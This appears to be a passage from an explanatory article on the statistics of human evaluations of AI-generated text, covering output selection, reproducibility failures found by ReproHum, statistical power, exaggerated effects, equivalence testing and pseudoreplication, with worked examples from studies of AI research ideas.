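average of shown outputs = average of all outputs + r × g × s

Here *s* is the standard deviation of quality among outputs on the same topic. The gain *g* is how many standard deviations the best of a group is above the group's mean, on average. It is 0.56 for the best of two and 1.54 for the best of ten. The correlation *r* measures how closely the selector's judgment matches the panel's, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match).

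Suppose that the 20 proposals that averaged 5.4 were selected in this way, and that *s* is 0.8 points. The table gives the average the panel would have awarded to all the system's proposals:

| Proposals per topic | Perfect selector (r = 1) | Moderately good selector (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

With ten proposals per topic and a perfect selector, selection accounts for 1.2 of the 5.4 points. A reader who tries the system once should expect a proposal scoring about 4.2.

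In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas had a significantly higher overall score than the human ideas only when a researcher had picked the AI ideas by hand.

Selecting which outputs to rate can also reverse a ranking of models. Popp and colleagues had four models answer the same question about a page on their institute's intranet, 20 times each, and had people rate only each model's best and worst answers. GPT-4 came first on average because even its worst answer was decent. But the best single answer always came from a weaker model, usually Luminous Base, which had won only 5% of its comparisons on a public leaderboard where GPT-4 won 97%. If the researchers had kept only the best answers, GPT-4 would not have ranked first. The study used one question and 20 raters, but any team that compares an erratic model with a consistent one could run into the same problem.

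Selecting outputs is legitimate when the selection is part of the claim. Many people ask an AI system for ten ideas and use the best, and a study can test that combination of person and system. The paper then has to state how many outputs there were and who chose among them, not just label a few examples "representative".

### Errors in running the study

A well-designed study can still go wrong in execution. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from ReproHum, a project in which about 20 laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it was to find studies to repeat.

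The team searched a leading conference and a leading journal in computational linguistics for papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 177. They removed those that only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters, which left 116. Fewer than 5% could be repeated from public information alone. The team wrote to every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many no longer had the files, often because a graduate student had moved on. The team obtained complete details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

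This figure concerns missing information, and a poorly documented study may still have been a good one. But the team then selected six well-documented experiments to repeat, and Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report that every one had flaws. (A year earlier, one of the six had still looked clean.) They describe five kinds:

- **Coding errors**, in two of the six experiments. One program recorded only the last factual error in each sentence, so it undercounted errors. In another case, a script showed raters the outputs of one system twice and never showed those of another.
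- **Inappropriate exclusion of raters or ratings**, in three. Some researchers dropped participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, with no written rule.
- **Reporting errors**, in two. One paper gave the number of inputs as 50 for each of two settings, when it was 50 in total.
- **Faulty collection of responses**, in one. Raters had to type a list of scores separated by commas, one for each sentence, and observers saw some of them enter two scores for three sentences.
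- **Ethical flaws**, in one. The researchers published identification codes that could reveal who the raters were.

Excluding outliers is the easiest of these errors to mistake for good practice. In an anonymised example from Thomson and colleagues, four raters give one sentence the scores 1, 1, 2 and 0. The researchers exclude any score that is further from the middle value than the typical distance, which is 0.5 here. That removes the 2 and the 0 and leaves two raters in perfect agreement. The usual cut-off is three times as wide and would have kept all four scores.

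Not all of these flaws affected the results. The ethical flaw didn't, and the researchers who had the faulty script said they introduced the mistake later, when they documented their code. Six experiments are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, but they came from researchers who had kept their files and were willing to share them, and there is no reason to think that the others were more careful.

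Peer review would have caught few of these errors. Reiter points out in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that reviewers usually have no access to the code or the rating interface, and not enough time to study them if they do. Thomson and colleagues cite a comparison from medicine, in which Carlisle examined trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found flaws in 44% of those for which he had individual patient data, and in 2% of the others.

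### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

ReproHum's partner laboratories went on to repeat experiments with new raters, the same outputs and instructions as close as possible to the originals. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, compare eight such repeats with the six original studies:

| What raters judged | Repeats | Did the systems come out in the same order? |
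|---|---|---|
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 2 | Yes, in both |
| How informative summaries were | 1 | Yes, with nearly identical scores |
| How readable questions about children's stories were | 1 | Yes, but every score was lower |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | Yes in one, reversed in the other |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 1 | Only for 6 of 15 pairs of systems |
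| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 1 | Only for 1 of 3 pairs of systems |

The readability study shows why a score needs something to compare it with. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main system fell from 4.71 to 3.85 with the new raters, but the baseline and the reference questions also fell, and the order stayed the same. But in the study of rewritten sentences, the system that had come first, with about 90 out of 100, came last with 46.

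The definitions study also bears on authors as raters. August, Reinecke and Smith (2022) had compared three systems that write definitions of scientific terms, and authors of the paper had taken part in the rating. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, gave the same 300 definitions to two doctoral students in psychology who had no stake in the result. The figures are the percentages of definitions in which both raters found a factual error:

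| System | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The SVM reranker, which the original paper had introduced, went from the fewest errors to the most. The original raters may have favoured their own system, or the new raters, who had no training in medicine or physics, may have been unable to tell good definitions of terms from those fields from bad ones. Belz and colleagues also had a set of AI models check the definitions. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of them, the same order as in the original study, and Belz and colleagues conclude that the original is more likely to be right. August and colleagues could have settled the matter by adding two raters from outside the team.

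In the repeats from 2023 to 2025, results tended to be closer to the original when there were more raters and when raters compared outputs instead of scoring each one alone. The average variation between original and repeat was about 16% of the score for comparisons and 23% for direct scores. These studies differed in many other ways, so the rating method may not be the cause.

### The rating method

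Popp and colleagues tested the effect of the rating method more directly. They gave the same eight answers, two from each of four models, to four groups of five people. Each group used a different method: scores from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, the best and worst of four answers, or a yes-or-no verdict on each quality. GPT-4 came first and Mistral 7B last with every method. Luminous Base was second when people chose between two answers, and Llama 2 was second with the other three methods.

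However, each method had its own five raters, so the people changed along with the method. Five other people using the same method might also have swapped the order of the middle two models, and Popp and colleagues say their groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models. If each person had used all four methods on different answers, differences between people would largely have cancelled out.

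Choosing between pairs also took people longer, 61 minutes on average against 26 for scoring, because eight answers make 28 pairs. A team that tries several methods and reports the one that favours its system has selected its result, much as it might select its outputs. This is one reason to pre-register the method.

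## What a small number of raters can show

Even if the invented team had hidden the source of every proposal, shown its raters an unselected sample and checked its code, another five raters would still give an average other than 5.4, because people differ. The team can use the scores it already has to estimate how far another panel's average might be from 5.4.

### The uncertainty of an average

The five raters' averages were 5.0, 5.8, 6.1, 4.4 and 5.7. The standard deviation measures how far such values typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, the team subtracts 5.4 from each value, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 1.90. It then divides by the number of raters minus one and takes the square root:

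standard deviation = √(1.90 / 4) = 0.69

The mean of a panel varies less than the average of a single rater, because strict and lenient raters partly cancel out. The standard error estimates how far a panel's mean typically lies from the mean of everyone the panel represents:

standard error = 0.69 / √5 = 0.31

A 95% confidence interval extends a certain number of standard errors on either side of the mean. In large samples that number is 1.96. Five raters give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the number rises to 2.78, a value from the t distribution, which statisticians use for small samples:

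5.4 ± 2.78 × 0.31 = about 4.5 to 6.3

If the raters vary as much as these five do, the interval depends on the size of the panel as follows:

| Raters | t value | Standard error | Interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.49 | ± 6.2 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.40 | ± 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.31 | ± 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.22 | ± 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.15 | ± 0.3 |

With two raters, the interval is wider than the 1-to-7 scale. With three, the most common number in language research, it would run from 3.7 to above 7.

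The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of raters. It assumes that the five are like a random draw from a larger group, which here can only be people much like them. If everyone in the laboratory shares a taste for a certain kind of proposal, the interval doesn't reflect it. It doesn't cover the choice of proposals either. All five raters read the same 20, so an unusually good batch would raise all their averages without widening the interval.

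The team also can't use the interval alone to compare the AI system with human experts. Even if the team knew that human experts' proposals would score exactly 5.0 with such raters, it couldn't say which were better, because 5.0 lies inside the interval. Counting all 100 ratings as separate data points would make the interval much narrower, but ratings by the same person are not independent.

### Five votes and twenty clean outputs

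Researchers often calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real difference. By convention, they call the result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

Suppose five raters each compare an AI proposal with a human one, and all five prefer the AI proposal. If raters had no real preference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and all five would agree with probability 2/32 (1/32 for each proposal). The p-value is therefore 0.0625. This is the sign test, and with it a panel of five can never reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, however good the AI proposal is. Six unanimous raters give a p-value of 0.031. If one rater dissents, the panel needs at least nine people to reach significance.

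A team could halve the p-value with a one-sided test, which looks for a preference in only one direction. But the team would have to decide before seeing the data that it doesn't care whether the human proposals are better. A t-test, which uses the size of each rater's preference as well as its direction, can reach significance with five raters. It assumes that the preferences roughly follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to check that.

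Small samples of outputs have a similar limit. If raters find no errors in 20 AI answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, the chance that 20 answers in a row are correct is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. To rule out an error rate above 1%, a team needs about 300 answers without an error. This limit depends on the number of answers, so having more raters read the same 20 would not change it.

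### Power

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Power rises with the size of the true difference and the amount of data, and falls as ratings become more variable.

For two averages and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, a good approximation is:

ratings per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. By a common convention, a medium difference is half a standard deviation. For a difference of that size, the formula gives 63 ratings per condition, which a small correction raises to 64, if all the ratings are independent. With 20 per condition, the power is only about 34%.

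Pairing can cut the number of ratings needed from 128 to 68. The same rater scores an AI proposal and a human one on the same topic, and the team analyses the difference within each of 34 pairs. This assumes that the average within-pair difference is half the standard deviation of those differences, which is equivalent to the first case if the two scores in a pair correlate at 0.5. If they don't correlate, pairing saves no ratings.

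In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, the AI system led in novelty by about 0.6 standard deviations, averaged by idea. Many differences between AI systems are smaller. The number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings. To detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, a team would need about 250 independent ratings per condition.

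### The neglect of power in language research

Medical funders typically require a power calculation before they pay for a trial, but statistical power had received little attention in language research until Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined the power of typical studies in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They begin with an example in which 65% of all people prefer one of two chatbots. A study that asks 100 people has over an 80% chance of detecting this preference, while one that asks 25 has about a 30% chance. The smaller study also overestimates the preference whenever it gets a significant result in the right direction, because the sign test requires at least 18 of the 25 people, or 72%, to prefer the same chatbot.

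Card and colleagues then collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference, all of them between a new system and the best earlier one on a Likert scale. In 69% of the comparisons, raters saw 100 outputs or fewer, and 57% had three ratings per output. To estimate the power of such designs, they used a simulation, which works as follows:

1. Assume a true difference between the two systems, and assume how much outputs and raters vary.
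2. Have a computer generate a set of ratings from those assumptions, and run the planned significance test on it.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

The estimates use the variation between outputs and raters in several large published datasets. For the more variable datasets, which were typical, three raters and 100 outputs were enough to detect a difference only if it was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on the invented team's scale from 1 to 7. For the less variable datasets, detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.3 points on the team's scale, took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 outputs.

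Card and colleagues used the datasets they could get, which involve older systems, so the exact thresholds may not apply to experts reading research proposals. Their more general finding, that the usual design can detect only large differences, follows from the arithmetic and has held up. It seems to have had little influence on practice, since the papers that Mei and colleagues coded contained no power calculations.

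Gehrmann and colleagues point out that most papers further reduce the power of their tests by treating the steps of a rating scale as equally spaced numbers. They also cite a 2021 survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation reported any statistical analysis of their results.

### Exaggerated results

A study with low power is likely to miss a real difference, and when it does find a difference, the estimate is usually too large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overestimate a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

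Suppose the AI proposals really are better than the human ones by 0.3 points out of 7, and the invented team's estimate of the difference has a standard error of 0.35. The estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.35, or about 0.69 points, from zero, which happens about 14% of the time. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 2.3 times the size of the real difference, and the average one is about 2.9 times its size, or around 0.9 points.

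This example uses the large-sample critical value of 1.96. With five raters the critical value is 2.78, so a difference would have to be at least 0.97 points to be significant, more than three times the true difference.

How bad the exaggeration is depends only on the ratio of the true difference to the standard error. The figures below assume that estimates follow a bell curve around the truth:

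| True difference, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.86 (the example above) | 14% | 2.9 times | 2% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |

Even a large sample can have this problem if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people that found the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. But other research on birth ratios usually finds differences of around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong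 sign 19% of the time.

Researchers sometimes reason that a difference must be very strong if even a tiny study found it. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes this as a fallacy, because a result can reach significance by luck. If three raters find a significant advantage for an AI system, the advantage will therefore probably shrink when someone repeats the study.

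To calculate the exaggeration, a researcher needs an estimate of the true difference from outside the study, because the study's own result may be exaggerated. Card and colleagues also advise against using a study's own result to calculate its power afterward.

Some statisticians dislike the method partly because it needs an outside estimate. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Daniël Lakens and colleagues, recommends instead reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. In a reply published with Lakens's blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Gelman still recommends using the calculations regularly, though he rarely needs them in his own work because he seldom selects results by significance.

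For a small human evaluation, the two approaches lead to similar conclusions. The critical effect size in the example is 0.69 points, which the team can calculate without guessing the true difference. Anyone who finds a true lead that large implausible already has reason to distrust a significant result.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "as good as"

Suppose instead that the team's AI proposals average 5.4 and the human ones 5.5, and that the standard error of the difference is again 0.35. The difference is far from significant, and the team might write that its system "matches human experts". But with five raters, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.07 to 0.87, so the AI proposals could be a full point worse than the human ones.

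A smaller panel is more likely to find no significant difference between an AI system and an expert, so a team that treats "not significant" as "equal" can make the two look equal by collecting less data. With two raters, almost any AI system would appear to match almost any expert.

No statistical test can prove that two averages are exactly equal. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that researchers can instead choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the true difference is smaller than that. This value is called the equivalence margin, and the team has to fix it before seeing the data, since otherwise it could pick a margin to fit its result.

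*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the AI proposals are worse by more than the margin, and the other whether they are better by more than the margin. If the team can reject both possibilities, it can call the two conditions equivalent. In practice, the team checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error.

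With a margin of 0.5 points, four possible results would look like this:

| Raters | AI minus human | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | −1.07 to 0.87 | −0.85 to 0.65 | The study can't tell |
| 22 | −0.1 | −0.45 to 0.25 | −0.39 to 0.19 | Equivalent |
| 22 | −0.8 | −1.15 to −0.45 | −1.09 to −0.51 | The AI proposals are worse |
| 100 | −0.2 | −0.35 to −0.05 | −0.33 to −0.07 | Slightly worse, but equivalent |

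A difference can be real and still too small to matter, so the last row is not a contradiction. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study that uses both kinds of test, interprets such a result the same way.

The five-rater panel could not have shown equivalence. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 90% interval for their difference would have been ±0.75, wider than the margin. The team would need a little over 20 raters, with preferences that vary as much as these, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no real difference.

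Choosing the margin is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Researchers use 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because that is about where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Most ratings of AI text have no comparable threshold. The invented team could ask raters to score pairs of proposals and also say whether one is noticeably better, then see what score difference corresponds to a noticeable one. If it only wants to claim that its system is at least as good as the experts, it can test the lower limit alone.

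The knee-replacement paper's claim of "comparable performance" needs a margin of this kind. Without one, readers can't know how large a difference still counts as "comparable".

### How three recent papers justify their numbers

Some papers discuss whether their samples are large enough. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic metric that scores whether a simplified sentence from a French-language insurance contract keeps its legal meaning. Five law students rated 297 simplifications by GPT-4 Turbo on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers tested how well their metric and several others matched these ratings.

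In a standard form about the evaluation, Beauchemin and colleagues report a power of 0.33 for the comparison between the two best metrics on these 297 outputs, calculated with Card and colleagues' software. If the difference they assumed is real, a study of this size would miss it two times out of three, and a significant result would overstate it by a factor of about 1.7 on average. The calculation concerns the number of outputs, so it doesn't settle whether five raters were enough.

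Few papers publish a figure this unflattering. Unlike a table of scores alone, it gives readers a reason to be careful with the claim that the new metric beats the second-best one. Collecting more data would have been expensive, since each student already worked up to 30 hours and the total budget for ratings was $5,000.

In *SHOE*, Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) defend using a panel of five. Their metric scores how close an AI model's description of what someone is doing in a picture is to the correct label, for example "touch a giraffe" when the label is "pet a giraffe". Five people rated the similarity of 500 pairs of descriptions from 0 to 4. For a single pair, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.76, which gives a standard error of 0.76 / √5, or 0.34. Noack and colleagues call this small relative to the scale's range and conclude that five raters are enough.

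With five raters, the 95% interval for one pair's average is about ±0.9. That interval should be compared with the differences the study needs to detect, not with the range of the scale. An average of 2 ("related but easily distinguishable") is compatible with anything from about 1.1 to 2.9. Two pairs' averages would have to differ by nearly a whole step, on a scale with only four steps, to tell the pairs apart.

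However, Noack and colleagues' main claim doesn't depend on any single pair. Across all 500 pairs, their metric's scores correlate with the average human ratings at 0.80 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.83), and errors in individual averages tend to lower such a correlation. Five raters are probably enough for that claim, at least if it is about agreement with these five people. The interval reflects only the choice of pairs, so it doesn't show how much the correlation might change with another panel.

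A third paper, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), measured how many raters it needed to rank seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. Its 1,915 raters made more than 120,000 comparisons between pairs of recordings. The researchers then repeated the ranking with smaller groups of raters and checked how closely each result matched the full ranking. Their target was a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

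It took about 100 raters to reach the target with seven systems, and about 200 with five. The target itself probably explains why fewer systems needed more raters. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a ranking of five but only to 0.96 in a ranking of seven, so a ranking of seven can contain a mistake and still meet the target.

The ranking of the systems became stable before their scores did. With 100 to 200 raters, the confidence intervals were still about 17 to 21 points wide on average, while the systems in second and third place were about 5 points apart. The order of those two was unclear even with the full data. Anand and colleagues also found that 200 raters needed about 1,000 different sentences to produce a stable ranking of five or seven systems.

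Not every evaluation needs 100 raters. This one covered ten languages and several systems of similar quality, which both make it harder to settle a ranking. A much smaller panel could have distinguished the best system, which won 70% of its comparisons, from the worst, which won 19%.

### What a few raters can do

A small panel is good at finding failures. If an AI system makes a certain error in 20% of its answers, a sample of 20 answers will contain at least one such error 99% of the time. If the rate is 10%, the chance is still 88%. One confirmed case shows that the error happens, and one qualified person can often confirm it. But a sample of 20 will miss an error that occurs in 1 answer out of 50 about two times out of three, so finding no errors is weak evidence that such errors don't occur.

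A small panel can also reveal large differences. In the comparison with a standard error of 0.35, a study with five raters would produce a significant result nearly nine times out of ten if the true difference were 1.5 points out of 7. A team that expects its system to be far better or far worse than the alternative can reasonably start with a small panel, as long as it reports the confidence interval and doesn't treat a nonsignificant result as proof that the systems are equal.

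Pilots are useful too, but a significant result in a pilot is a poor guide to the size of a difference. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that pilots often have extremely low power, so a significant result probably overstates the effect grossly. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how medical researchers use the inflated estimate to plan the main trial, recruit too few patients, fail to detect an effect and then blame the treatment.

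The same could happen to the invented team. If it measured a lead of 0.86 points in its pilot when the real lead was 0.3, it would plan a main study with about an eighth of the data it needed. It would do better to plan for the smallest lead it cares about.

A five-person pilot gives only a rough estimate of how much raters vary. The standard deviation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.0, and the number of raters the main study needs rises with the square of the standard deviation. The team should therefore calculate its sample size for several values in that range, as Card and colleagues recommend for any quantity researchers have to guess.

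## Why many ratings from the same few people are not many data points

Suppose the invented team's 20 AI proposals are each on a different topic, and the team adds a human-written proposal on each topic. The same five raters score all 40 proposals without knowing where they came from. For every rater and topic, the team subtracts the human proposal's score from the AI proposal's, which gives 5 × 20 = 100 differences. It might then run a significance test that treats all 100 as independent.

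The 100 differences between AI and human scores would be separate data points if 100 people had each judged a different topic, but only five people took part. If rater C likes the AI system's long experiment plans, C's difference rises on all 20 topics, and adding a twenty-first would only record the same taste again. Similarly, if the human proposal on one topic is unusually weak, all five raters' differences for that topic rise together.

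A study's unit of analysis is what it counts as one independent data point. Biologists call the mistake of choosing too small a unit pseudoreplication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984. Someone who measures the same plant ten times has ten measurements but still doesn't know how much plants differ.

Psychologists know the mistake from *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973), which criticized experiments that gave people a list of words and drew conclusions about language in general. The researchers treated the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as a fixed set, as if every repeat of the experiment would use the same list. A significant result then shows only that other people would probably react the same way to those particular words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments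 and found that in extreme cases the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended one.

Social psychologists mostly ignored the warnings. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they routinely show participants pictures of particular people to represent whole ethnic groups, and seldom account for the choice of pictures in the analysis. In an evaluation of AI outputs, the raters correspond to the participants, and the outputs to the words or pictures.

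### How much uncertainty raters and topics add

When every rater scores every output, the design is crossed. For a crossed design with an AI output and a human output on each topic, the uncertainty of the average difference has three parts:

variance of the average difference = a²/R + b²/I + 2s²/(R × I)

Here *R* is the number of raters and *I* the number of topics. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The other three letters are standard deviations, and the values below are invented but plausible for a scale from 1 to 7:

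- **a = 0.6** is how much raters differ in their preference for the AI proposals. If the average rater prefers them by 0.3 points, one rater might prefer them by 0.9 and another might prefer the human ones by 0.3.
- **b = 0.8** is how much the AI system's lead varies from topic to topic.
- **s = 1.2** is the noise left in a single rating, such as a lapse of attention or one rater's reaction to one particular proposal. Its square counts twice because each difference contains two ratings.

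Rater leniency and topic difficulty don't appear in the formula because they cancel in the subtraction. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) derives this formula, in different notation, along with formulas for more than a dozen other designs.

For five raters and 20 topics, the variance is 0.36/5 + 0.64/20 + 2.88/100 = 0.133, so the standard error is 0.36. More than half of the variance comes from the first term, the choice of raters.

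The team could choose a different unit of analysis, and each choice gives a different standard error from the same ratings. The last column shows how often a test at the usual 0.05 level would find a significant difference if the AI and human proposals were equally good on average:

| What the team counts | Data points | Standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's difference on each topic | 100 | 0.19 | 29% |
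| Each topic, averaged over the raters | 20 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Each rater, averaged over the topics | 5 | 0.32 | 7% |
| Both raters and topics, as two samples | 5 and 20 | 0.36 | 5% |

A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between raters and between topics together, gives the analysis in the last row.

Collecting more ratings from the same people makes the first analysis more misleading, because it treats every difference as independent. With five raters and 200 topics, the team would have 1,000 differences and would calculate a standard error of about 0.06, when the true one is 0.28. It would then find a significant difference about two times out of three even if no real difference existed.

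The second and third rows are sometimes correct. If the team only wants to know which proposals its own five members prefer, it can average over them and count topics, because they aren't standing in for other raters. If it cares only about these 20 proposals from each source, it can count raters. Most papers make claims about reviewers and proposals in general, and those claims need the last row.

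Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that psychologists had misunderstood Clark's criticism. According to Schuurman (2011), they argued that matching the items in the two conditions, or using the same items in both, greatly reduces the bias from counting only participants. The team's study benefits somewhat from this, because the AI and human proposals share topics and an easy topic can't favour one side. But the two proposals on a topic are still different texts, and either may be unusually good or bad for its source. Matching topics doesn't remove that variation, which is part of *b*.

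### Why more topics can't replace more raters

The formula also gives the value of a larger study. The last column of this table shows how many independent differences, each from a different rater on a different topic, would give the same standard error:

| Raters | Topics | Differences collected | Standard error | Worth as many independent differences as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.36 | 29 |
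| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.24 | 68 |

Using ten times as many topics lowers the standard error less than using four times as many raters, even though it takes two and a half times as much reading. With five raters, the standard error can't fall below √(0.36/5) = 0.27 however many topics they rate, because the first part of the formula doesn't contain *I*, the number of topics.

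This also limits power. If the AI proposals were really better by 0.5 points, a study with five raters and unlimited topics would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Judd and colleagues write that this result surprises many researchers, who assume that a large enough sample of either raters or stimuli will always make up for a small sample of the other. In psychology, the small sample is usually the stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets to judge. Studies of AI-written text have the opposite problem. The typical study that Mei and colleagues coded has three raters and 170 outputs.

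### A study whose conclusion depended on the unit

The choice of unit of analysis changed the result of an unusually thorough test of AI research ideas. In an earlier comparison by Si and colleagues, experts rated written ideas that nobody had tried out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid researchers to carry out some of those ideas.

Sixty-six people signed up, and 43 finished. One project ended because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other dropouts had personal reasons. Each person chose topics they knew and then received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether an expert or the AI system had written it. Of those who finished, 19 carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas.

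They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. They received $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. At the average hours, that comes to about $114,000 for 43 data points, before computing costs.

Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, at least four for each project. They saw the paper and the code and gave scores from 1 to 10. The researchers analysed the scores twice, first counting each review as a data point and then counting each project. The averages in the table are over reviews, and the p-values include a correction for testing several criteria:

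| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | p-value, counting 181 reviews | p-value, counting 43 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.93 | 4.73 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Excitement | 4.52 | 3.90 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 4.84 | 4.12 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Overall | 4.00 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness (5.38 to 4.73) and the overall score when the analysis treated each review as a data point, but not on any measure when it treated each project as one.

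The two analyses also used different tests. The reviews were analyzed with one-sided tests, which tested only for a human lead, and the projects with two-sided tests. This difference explains little of the change. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, two-sided tests on the reviews would give p-values of about 0.03 for all four criteria, which is still significant. One-sided tests on the projects would roughly halve the p-values, leaving the smallest at about 0.09.

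Most of the change comes from the unit. Reviews of the same project share whatever is good or bad about that project, including how well one person carried out the idea. If the average project has *m* reviews, and two reviews of the same project correlate at *ρ*, the true standard error is larger than the one calculated from separate reviews by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is 4.2. The paper doesn't report the correlation *ρ*. If it were 0.3, for example, the factor would be 1.4, and the 181 reviews would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones. That alone would raise a p-value of 0.02 to about 0.10.

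Counting projects is better because the claim is about ideas, and the study tried out 43 of them. A fifth or sixth reviewer for each project would have measured those 43 more accurately but added no ideas. Si and colleagues reach the same conclusion and write that they lack the statistical power to confirm their pre-registered hypothesis that the two kinds of idea differ after execution.

### Before and after

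Every executed idea already had scores from the earlier study, in which reviewers had seen only the written version. The researchers could therefore subtract each idea's score before execution from its score afterwards, and compare the changes:

| Criterion | Change in human ideas | Change in AI ideas | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
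| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points, and the human ideas lost at most 0.6. The difference is significant on all four criteria, even though each idea is counted only once.

Si and colleagues explain that the subtraction removes differences in quality between ideas, which would otherwise hide the effect. This works if ideas with high scores before execution also have high scores afterwards. But the two scores barely correlated, with coefficients from −0.32 to 0.21, so the subtraction can't have removed much.

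The before-and-after comparison gives a clearer result mainly because it measures how much the AI ideas' lead changed. For excitement, they led human ideas by 1.25 points on paper and trailed by 0.59 points after execution, a change of 1.84 points. About two thirds of that change comes from the lead on paper, so the comparison shows that the lead shrank, but not that human ideas led to better projects.

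Luck may also have contributed to the 2-point fall, but it could account for only a few tenths of a point. An idea that scored high partly because its reviewers were generous will tend to score lower with new reviewers. The 24 AI ideas averaged 5.38 overall before execution, compared with 4.85 and 5.34 for the two AI conditions in the earlier study.

### Ratings as a stand-in for results

Reviewers in this study could not reliably tell from a written research idea how good the finished project would be. For effectiveness, the correlation between the score reviewers predicted and the score other reviewers gave after seeing the results was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, the AI ideas that reviewers had liked most on paper tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.32.

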